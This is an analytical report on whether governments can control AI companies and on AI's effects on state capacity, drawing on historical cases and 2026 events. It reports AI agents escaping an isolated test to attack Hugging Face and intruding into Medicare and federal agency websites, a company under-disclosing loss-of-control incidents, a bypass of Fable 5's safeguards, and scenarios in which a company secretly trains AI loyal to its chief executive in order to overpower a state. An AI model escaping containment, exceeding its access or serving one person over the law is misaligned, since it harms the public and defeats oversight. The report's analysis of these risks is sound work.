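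A constant risk of disappearing can't explain how long every company lasts. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if the world had 100 million companies and each faced a risk of about 10% a year, around 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies, especially in Japan and Europe, are centuries old. The oldest was reputedly Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578. It went into liquidation in 2006, when another company bought its assets.

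### Forecasts that the internet would dissolve the state

In the 1990s some writers expected computers to end the state's power. John Perry Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather". Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that people online had no reason to fear governments' means of enforcement. He was responding to a new American telecommunications law. In the covering email, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration*, he complained that the law would fine people $250,000 for swearing online.

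In the declaration, Barlow pronounces people's virtual selves immune to government but accepts that they will "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". This weakens his argument, because anyone who posts something online has a body, and usually a bank account and an internet provider, all within reach of some government. Another part of the state, the US Supreme Court, freed the internet from the ban on indecency by striking it down in 1997. Crick (2017), in *21st anniversary of "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace"*, records that when someone asked Barlow in 2004 about the declaration's optimism, he replied that "we all get older and smarter".

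*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former *Times* editor William Rees-Mogg, made a more economic argument. A government can tax a factory because the factory can't move, but Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected the most productive people to earn their living online, keep their money in encrypted digital cash and live wherever they liked. Governments would then have to compete for them as shops compete for customers, and the large nation state would lose its revenue and break up.

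Some of this happened. Bitcoin appeared in 2009, some people do choose where to live for tax reasons, and several countries sell residence or citizenship to the rich. But taxes took about a third of national income in the average rich country in 2000 and still do. Most people's income comes through an employer who reports it, and most wealth sits in banks, companies and houses. Governments also adapted, and since 2017 tax authorities in many countries have automatically shared information about foreigners' bank accounts.

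The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) why the predictions had failed. A government that can't reach a foreign website can still pressure the people and companies at home that connect users to it, such as internet providers, search engines and banks. In their leading example, a Paris court in 2000 ordered the American company Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it couldn't tell where its users were, but technical experts told the court it could locate most of them, and Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French. It also had a subsidiary in France, with assets the court could seize. Early in 2001 Yahoo banned such items from its auctions altogether.

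Goldsmith and Wu thought that control could work without being perfect. A law against burglary works by making burglary risky, even though some burglaries still happen. A government can likewise make forbidden material troublesome enough to find that most people don't bother. Their argument shows that states kept their power over communication and can control the internet when they want to. Its weakness is that it doesn't show whether citizens kept any power over their states. China's government, for example, used the same methods to censor political speech.

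### A company with a currency and a company with an army

States prevailed over Facebook's attempt to launch a currency, as they had over Yahoo's auctions. In June 2019 Facebook and 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, announced Libra, a digital currency backed by a reserve of ordinary currencies and government debt. Facebook had more than two billion users, so Libra could have become one of the most widely used currencies almost at once. Central banks worried about losing control of money, and France's finance minister said France could not allow Libra in Europe.

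In October 2019 two American senators wrote to the payments companies Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that regulators might look closely at all of their payment business if they stayed in Facebook's digital currency project. All three left within days, and PayPal had left the week before. Facebook and the remaining partners cut the plan down to coins tied to single currencies and renamed it Diem. They still couldn't get approval from American regulators, and in January 2022 they sold what was left to a bank.

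Officials and politicians took two and a half years to stop Libra, a private digital currency, though in Lewis and Runciman's conversation the US Treasury kills it in an instant. They did this without a ban, by frightening its partners and withholding their approval. Private digital money later grew, much of it in coins pegged to the dollar, and in 2025 Congress passed a law that allowed these coins but set terms on who may issue them.

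The East India Company is a harder case because it had soldiers. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. At first it kept guards for its trading posts. In the 1740s and 1750s it raised regiments, mostly of Indian soldiers under British officers, to fight the French and their Indian allies. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The company used this money to hire more soldiers and conquer more territory, which it then taxed. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men.

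The company used this army to end other states. Fazal writes that Britain signed treaties with the Indian states of Sindh, Punjab and Nagpur but never set up diplomatic missions there, a slight that often came before an invasion. The company annexed all three between 1843 and 1854.

But the company's charter, directors and shareholders were in London. In 1772 it ran short of money and asked the government for a loan, and Parliament used the occasion to start regulating it. A law of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading in 1833, but the company went on governing India on behalf of the British state.

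In 1857 much of the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied against its employer, and the revolt spread across northern India. British forces put it down with great brutality, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and troops to the Crown. Even this transfer needed people's consent. Many of the company's European soldiers objected that they had not been consulted, and thousands took their discharge. The company continued to exist, with almost no functions, until Parliament dissolved it in 1874.

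The state's victory over the company did not make government more accountable to the Indians who had lived under company rule. They could not vote for the company's directors or for the Parliament that replaced them.

### Whether the record carries over to AI

History gives good reason to expect that states and companies of some kind will still exist after major technological change, but much less reason to expect any particular one to survive. Most listed companies vanish within a few decades, and neither age nor power has reliably protected states. The United States and OpenAI may both last, but the survival of institutions in general is weak evidence that they will, and even weaker evidence that they will keep their rank.

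The Yahoo and Libra cases are more useful than the survival rates because they show that states won by threatening something valuable within their reach. This could work on an AI company with very few employees, since it would still have data centres, bank accounts and customers. It would work less well on someone running a copied AI model on their own machines, because Goldsmith and Wu's argument depends on states having an intermediary to pressure.

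Other parts of the record depend on institutions' need for human workers. Earlier technologies removed some jobs but left states and companies needing large numbers of people for others. Industrialisation increased that need, because factories needed workers, mass armies needed conscripts, and both needed clerks who could read. Institutions have never stopped needing human work across the board, so the record offers no direct evidence of what they would do if that happened.

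Replacing people with machines could make existing organisations safer. The East India Company lost India after its soldiers mutinied, and an army of machines might not mutiny. Conquered states have often re-emerged because their people made them hard to hold, and this may matter less if machines do the policing. A conqueror who wanted data centres and power stations would also need less cooperation from the population than one who wanted an economy that relied on skilled workers.

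AI could equally make states and corporations less safe. New rivals to a state or a large company have always had to recruit, train and pay thousands of people, which takes years and is hard to hide. If AI can do those people's work, a small group could challenge an established organisation much more quickly. Imperfect alignment adds a danger with no precedent in earlier upheavals, since no earlier machine could pursue an aim its owners hadn't intended.

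The speed at which a new kind of power grows also affects whether states can control it. States have usually been slow to respond, but they have had enough time. Parliament began regulating the East India Company in 1773 and took its army away 85 years later. It had that long partly because the army could grow only as fast as officers could recruit and drill men. States may have less time with AI, because some researchers expect a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise much faster than before.

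## Can governments still make AI companies obey?

A frontier AI company has data centres, offices and bank accounts within a government's reach. During 2026 American authorities repeatedly tested how much control this gives them, and the results were mixed.

### What each side can use against the other

A state has several levers over a company on its territory:

- **Force:** Police can enter a data centre, seize the machines and arrest the people in charge. They rarely need to, because companies know they could.
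- **Licences:** A government can ban the release of a model without its permission, as it does with new medicines. By December 2026 Congress had passed no such law for AI.
- **Export controls:** These stop sensitive technology from reaching foreigners. American rules can treat showing it to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so they also affect a company's own staff and its customers at home.
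- **Procurement:** Governments are big customers. They can stop buying from a company and press their contractors to stop too.
- **Courts:** A government can sue for penalties, or for an order that makes the company change how it works.
- **Energy and land:** A large data centre needs planning permission and a grid connection, and public authorities can delay or refuse both.

Companies have leverage too, and expertise is probably their most important source of it. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the leading companies understand what they are building better than regulators do. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The private figure is more than thirty times larger, although the two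 don't measure quite the same thing.

A company with a model that nobody else can match can also refuse to sell it, or sell it with conditions. It can threaten to move abroad, but this threat is weaker than it sounds because, although researchers can move quickly, new data centres take years to build and an export order could stop the company from taking its models.

AI companies can also lobby over the rules they will have to obey, and companies that ask for rules often help write them. When Anthropic and OpenAI warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) raised the question of what they had to gain. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dined alone with President Trump one Sunday that month and brought the Senate majority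 leader suggestions for an AI bill the next day.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. A week earlier, Trump had signed an order under which the government could vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the order described taking part as voluntary, and officials were still working out the scheme.

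The US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

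The government was worried about a report from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique had turned up only minor weaknesses in software, which other public models could find too, and argued that hardly any new frontier model could be released if the government held every company to this standard. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

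On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. The same day OpenAI said it would comply with the administration's request to offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable, and Anthropic put it back online the next day.

Anthropic gave up much more than the government did. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work with the official testers, and computing power for their research. In return, the government restored what it had taken away. Anthropic never accepted that the order was justified, and it reports that government testers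 found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

Officials took two and a half years to stop Libra, but Fable was offline by the next day. The order worked quickly because Fable ran only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and users had no downloaded copies to run themselves.

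The episode is good evidence that a state can still overpower a leading AI company, but much less reassuring about whether anyone can hold the state to account. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump in effect created a licensing system, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. In September a group of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Voters who have never seen the framework can't easily punish the government for applying it badly.

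### Two disputes that went to court

Anthropic had already refused another demand from the same government. It would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, meaning that its products could endanger military systems. No American firm had received this label before (Newman, 2026, *The table Carney wants a seat at?*). Segal adds that the armed forces were then using Claude to support operations in Iran, so they were relying on a company that the Pentagon had labelled a risk.

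The courts have reached different conclusions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes an August ruling by a federal court in California that a parallel designation, which the government had made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

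The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any company that supplies a model and can later change how it behaves. Armies have long bought weapons from private firms, but a shell manufacturer can't alter its shells after delivery.

Anthropic has kept its conditions despite the Pentagon's designation, which remains in place. Procurement seems to give the government little power over a company with so many other customers. Görgen reports that six months after the designation, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $2 trillion.

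On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In July, about 700 of the company's AI agents had escaped from what should have been an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and ignoring warning signs. It alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

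The complaint asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, too little to matter much to OpenAI. If it counted one for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and, probably more importantly, change its practices. The complaint also claims that OpenAI is a "public nuisance," a legal term that covers harm to rights a whole community shares.

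OpenAI has made some concessions outside court by publishing technical reports on the attack and tightening its test environments. But its spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims. Unlike a sudden export order, a court case requires both sides to give their reasons in public, but it is slow. Four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit, and a trial could take years.

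### A secret request and a public promise

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has dealt with the companies more quietly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. The NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

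OpenAI and Anthropic replied publicly on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had both restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

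So the companies gave way on secrecy, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused the research. He reports that the government has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he describes as "like a secret regulatory regime" and considers smart governance. If he is right, the American state controls AI companies more tightly than its published rules suggest. But officials learned about the weaknesses in encryption from the companies, and the government's power to stop dangerous research is of limited use if it depends on the researchers to report it.

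The administration asked for much less in its public agreement with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the agreement morally binding. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* quotes him telling reporters, "They're going to police themselves," and notes that the agreement is not legally enforceable but leaves open turning its measures into law.

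Görgen's main criticism is that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company that breaks its word. The reports go to an independent committee, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said would be each company's own board. Görgen also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been planning their own standards body since July, which would, among other things, decide how companies report incidents. The companies made a set of promises, but the government gave up the right to check them, at least for now. Companies also made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023, and the evidence they have published suggests they kept them unevenly.

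But the companies had not become too strong to regulate. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that two months later three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all called for tougher rules on the same day. Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block the training or release of a model, and argued that only a law would make every company comply. His position is partly self-interested, since a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Still, since the government could take Fable offline in a day, it could presumably have insisted on seeing an audit report, but it chose not to.

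### Why smaller countries have fewer levers

Most governments could not have issued the June order, because the company, its main offices and most of its computers were abroad. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. In 2024 American organisations produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese organisations produced 15 and European organisations produced three.

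For users in other countries, the June order meant that a foreign government switched off a product they were paying for, and their own governments had no say. Segal warns that technology companies could also cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over tax or regulation, much as SpaceX refused Ukraine satellite coverage near Crimea. The United States can answer such a threat with an order, but a country with no frontier company and few data centres has few ways to retaliate.

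OpenAI gave the Australian government low priority after one of the company's agents broke into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health system, in June 2026. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A few days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents that left this one out. It has since apologised.

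Newman, a fellow at the think tank Chatham House, concludes that companies have taken the place in geopolitics that middle powers such as Canada wanted. In one comparison, she notes that the chipmaker Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual national income. This exaggerates Nvidia's power, because market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits, while national income is what a country produces in one year. Germany can also tax, legislate and keep an army, which Nvidia can't.

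Middle powers have some leverage. The European Union has about 450 million potential customers, and its AI law lets it fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. But the United States has repeatedly pressed the Dutch government over which customers ASML may supply, so Washington partly controls even this advantage. Access to customers also gives less leverage over a company that can do without them. More worryingly, Segal predicts that middle powers will never be able to catch up if AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly.

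### How a lead of three months could become thirty

The United States could fall behind one of its own companies in the same way. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting and risk, makes this argument in a June 2026 blog post, *Could a company overpower nations?* Cotra (2026) starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already need it to find weaknesses before hackers with AI do. Auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI.

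A government can currently buy this protection from several suppliers, because the top companies are within a few months of one another. Cotra expects this to change if AI becomes as good as people at AI research. Each improvement would then help produce the next, and the leader could move far ahead before its rivals reached the same point.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and AI makes research ten times faster for any company that reaches a certain threshold. In the three months after A reaches it, A makes thirty months' worth of ordinary progress, while B makes three and reaches the threshold itself. B then also works ten times faster, so the gap stops growing, but A's models remain thirty months of ordinary progress ahead, even though B reaches each level only three months after A.

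Thirty months before December 2026 was June 2024, when the best models could reliably handle only short programming tasks that would take a person minutes. Today's models often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. An army defending itself with the older models against the newer ones would be in serious trouble.

The result depends heavily on both numbers. A three-month lead becomes nine months if research runs only three times faster, and a one-month lead becomes only ten months even with a tenfold speed-up. Leads could also shrink because employees change jobs and spies steal secrets. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials were worried about China stealing the companies' work on encryption. The calculation also assumes that progress speeds up as much as thinking does, but researchers who think ten times faster can't run ten times as many experiments on the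 same number of chips.

Cotra describes two ways a company with a large enough lead in AI could become more powerful than its government. The police and the army might come to depend entirely on its AI, which the company could have secretly trained to be loyal to its chief executive. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military. She calls this plausible but not certain, and says it depends on how fast AI takeoff is.

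### Forecasts of takeoff

Forecasters still disagreed sharply in late 2026 about how soon AI would surpass human experts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that November. All its authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Under these forecasts, AI could go from matching the best AI researchers to surpassing nearly every expert within months.

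The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but he changed his mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that month, he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

By contrast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He gave both estimates in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations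 can change.

Most of these are forecasts of dates, and a late takeoff could still be fast. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides a little direct evidence about speed. Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5, which the US government had thought dangerous enough to switch off in June, achieved 2%. So the models of last summer were a long way from doing this kind of research on their own. But models are improving so quickly that this result could be out of date within months, and AI can speed up human researchers a lot before it replaces them.

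A fast takeoff in research wouldn't automatically give a company military power, either. Weapons need materials, factories and testing grounds, and a company can't build those in secret as easily as it can train a model. Even thirty months of extra research wouldn't replace the time needed to build factories and produce weapons. This objection is fairly strong if the company has to build its own weapons. It is weak against cyberattacks, which need no factory, and doesn't apply if the army buys the company's AI and voluntarily hands over control.

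### Whether the state would step in first

A government that foresaw this could take over the company, and the research organisation Forethought thinks it probably would. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) concludes that the first project to build artificial general intelligence is less likely to end up governing the world if a private company runs it than if a government does. The company's own government starts with far greater force, can monitor the company, and can seize control or threaten to. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's post, predicted that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028 also fits this view.

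The June order supports them, since the government acted three days after launch on the basis of one disputed report. But Fable was a public product that anyone could test. A model that a company uses only internally is much harder to watch, even for the company, and a government can only intervene if it knows about a problem. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents got into websites of two federal agencies in mid-2026 and that OpenAI didn't notice. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions.

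American law could also slow a government takeover. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress, so he gave the mills back. That was extremely fast for the Court, but if AI research were moving ten times faster than normal, eight weeks would bring about eighteen months of ordinary progress. A government that expects to need this power would be wise to ask Congress for it in advance.

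Even a lawful takeover might not work if the company had already trained its AI to obey the chief executive. Soldiers could occupy the offices and data centres without controlling the AI. They would have to retrain it, probably with help from the people they had just removed. If the government could solve this problem, automation would make nationalisation easier, because the staff could no longer block it by threatening to leave. OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023, after the board fired the chief executive.

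Nationalisation would also shift the danger from companies to the government. Linch worried that the president and officials would then decide what the most powerful AI systems were trained to obey. Like Aschenbrenner, Forethought prefers a government project to a private one, because company boards were never designed to handle political power. But it expects a government takeover during a crisis to be hasty and to exclude other countries. It would prefer several democracies to share control from the start, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

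Cotra proposes two rules that stop short of nationalisation. The first would make companies sell to the public any model they use internally, so that no company could keep a large private advantage. This conflicts with what governments currently want. The American government let only approved organisations have Mythos 5, the kind of model the rule would put on sale, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software.

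Her second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone from secretly training them to do otherwise. Outside inspectors would check that companies complied with both rules. The second rule seems more promising, because an AI that put the law first would refuse an illegal order from a president as well as from a chief executive. But nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably does this, and such a model wouldn't protect against a government that changed the law before giving the order.

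## Does AI make governments better or worse at governing?

A government that can make AI companies obey can also use what they build. AI could help a tax office catch fraud or help police track a journalist around a city. Either use would add to state capacity, which is a state's ability to collect taxes, enforce laws and carry out its decisions. A state can therefore become more capable without serving its people any better. It can also fall behind if criminals and companies adopt AI before public agencies do.

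### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that freedom needs a strong state and a society strong enough to restrain it. Using Hobbes's name for the state, they distinguish an absent Leviathan, which is too weak to keep order or protect people's rights, from a despotic Leviathan, which is so strong that it crushes anyone who objects. The corridor is the space between them, and few societies have entered it and stayed there.

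*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence and gives several reasons why the corridor is narrow. Officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, so the balance between them never settles. The right balance also depends on a country's history and culture, so institutions are hard to copy from abroad. And a new technology can strengthen one side before the other has adjusted. Factories, for example, made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democratic governments adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining.

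Bullock and colleagues think AI could push a free society out of the corridor between despotism and a state that has lost control. The danger is despotism if governments gain most from AI, but the state may lose control if private groups adopt it much faster than governments do. The corridor is only a metaphor, though, and they offer no way to measure how close a country is to either edge.

### How AI could make the state too strong

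A government can regulate only what it can see. States have long used birth registers and company accounts to make society visible to them, or what the political scientist James Scott called "legible." AI makes gathering this kind of information much cheaper. Police used to look through camera footage after someone reported a crime, but a model can analyze footage from every camera all the time. Bullock and colleagues expect governments to monitor more of life and enforce existing rules more strictly.

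Many laws work only because officials don't always enforce them. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall software that let its cars roll through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police mostly ignore it unless someone is in danger. Once the regulator can see every rolling stop, that discretion disappears. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, because lawmakers might have to rewrite rules that were tolerable only while nobody enforced them fully.

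*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns of the opposite effect, that perfect enforcement by AI could obstruct legal reform. People often discredit a law by breaking it, and AI might prevent this. Millions of Americans kept drinking under Prohibition, which helped persuade the country to repeal it in 1933. If the police had caught every drinker, reformers couldn't have argued that the law was unworkable, but the public might have lost patience with it sooner.

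AI also changes who makes decisions inside government. Welfare caseworkers used to meet claimants and had some freedom to judge each case. Later, they worked at computers that limited their options. In what scholars call a system-level bureaucracy, software handles almost every case, and the few people who design and control it make the important choices. Until recently, this worked only for simple, repetitive decisions, but Bullock and colleagues expect capable AI to extend it to work that needs judgement.

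AI could make government fairer. The US tax authority audits many low-paid workers who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for old software to check. Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of these audits. Better AI could recognise harmless discrepancies and also check the complicated returns of the rich.

The drawback is that a mistake, or a cruel instruction, reaches everyone at once. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is an example. Software compared people's welfare payments with their tax records and assumed that they had earned their income evenly across the year. A student who had worked only in the summer could therefore appear to have been earning while on benefits. The government demanded about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people. The software did simple arithmetic and wasn't AI, but it had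 taken over from staff who used to check the figures with employers.

A court case ended the Robodebt scheme after the government conceded in 2019 that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on court challenges to automated decisions and argues that designers should build the principles of judicial review into AI systems from the start. Robodebt supports this argument, because ordinary judicial review took four years to arrive.

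### What facial recognition did in China

Most claims about AI and state power are predictions, but one careful study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), measured how local police in China bought facial recognition and what happened afterwards. Its data end in 2020, before chatbots and AI agents were in wide use.

They counted 9,267 episodes of unrest in news reports from 2014 to 2020, covering protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. They then searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from facial recognition firms. About 18 more episodes of unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, led to about 0.7 more police contracts with these firms in the next quarter, when the average was 1.7 a quarter. Put in standard deviations, a rise of one in unrest led to a rise of about 0.2 in police purchases.

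Growing cities might have had both more unrest and more technology, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to separate the two. A thunderstorm can affect whether people take to the streets, but it probably doesn't directly affect what software the police buy the following quarter. When they looked only at the unrest that weather helped to predict, the effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

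It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, because the police were buying most where people protested most. The study therefore measured how much protest increased when the weather favoured unrest. This increase was about a quarter smaller where the police had already built up one standard deviation more facial recognition, and half as large where they had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that modern local government in general did not cause the reduction.

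I would trust the purchasing result more than the protest result.

The estimate for protest is imprecise, and its simplest version is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The police also chose where to buy, so other differences between those places could explain part of the estimate.

The firms benefited from the arrangement. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Around half of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. So repression helped to pay for innovation, which in turn made repression easier. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression.

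The police forces that bought more facial recognition also went on to hire fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is an early, modest example of a state needing fewer people to enforce its orders.

This doesn't mean that China was better governed. Protests are one way for a central government to learn that local officials have stolen land or let a factory poison a river. If facial recognition keeps people from protesting, the river is still poisoned and the central government may not find out. The study also can't show how a country with independent courts and a free press would have used the same technology.

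### How AI could make the state too weak

AI can help a government see what people are doing, but it can also help people hide it. Bullock and colleagues point out that people could use AI to set up complex financial structures or invent convincing false identities. Even honest use could be a problem, because billions of AI agents acting for their users might generate more activity than any government agency could follow.

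In 2017, before modern AI, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student sent 7.7 million of them using simple software. AI can word every fake comment differently and give each a plausible argument, which would make them much harder to pick out.

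AI can help public agencies handle more work, but it may increase the work they receive by even more. Suppose a tax office can handle 10,000 objections a month, and AI makes its staff five times as productive, so they can handle 50,000. If AI also makes objecting so easy that 100,000 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 50,000 a month. The office can't just throw the extra objections away, because many may be justified and come from people who could never afford an accountant.

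Bullock and colleagues worry that a state in this position would lose legitimacy as well as capacity. People who can't get an answer from a public office look for a private provider, and armed groups or foreign governments could use AI to make things worse. Bullock and colleagues have no example of AI doing this to a state. When they wrote, the American government's inventory listed more than a thousand uses of AI, and none involved agents doing varied, complex tasks on their own. AI agents can now do such tasks, but research on what happens when governments use them has not caught up.

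### Whether AI weakens institutions from within

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, think AI will damage institutions from inside. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* they call it a "death sentence" for the civic institutions that democracy depends on, including the rule of law, universities and the press. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field, such as journalism, rather than an organisation, such as a newspaper. In this sense, a court could keep its building, budget and judges but fail as an institution because people had stopped believing that its judgments were reasoned.

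They argue that AI erodes expertise, because staff who hand their work to a machine lose their skills and have less to teach their successors. They say it also removes the stages of a decision at which someone might have objected, and isolates people from their colleagues, so that they no longer argue or feel committed to a common purpose.

The evidence is strongest on skills. Early studies suggest that people who use generative AI think less critically about their work and may come to rely on AI too much. But these studies look at individuals doing tasks, so they give little support to the claim that AI will destroy the legal system. Hartzog and Silbey also claim that AI can only look backwards because it depends on existing knowledge. The unexpected progress in mathematics that led AI companies to warn the NSA about encryption is evidence against this, although a system that is good at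 mathematics isn't necessarily good at judging a changing society.

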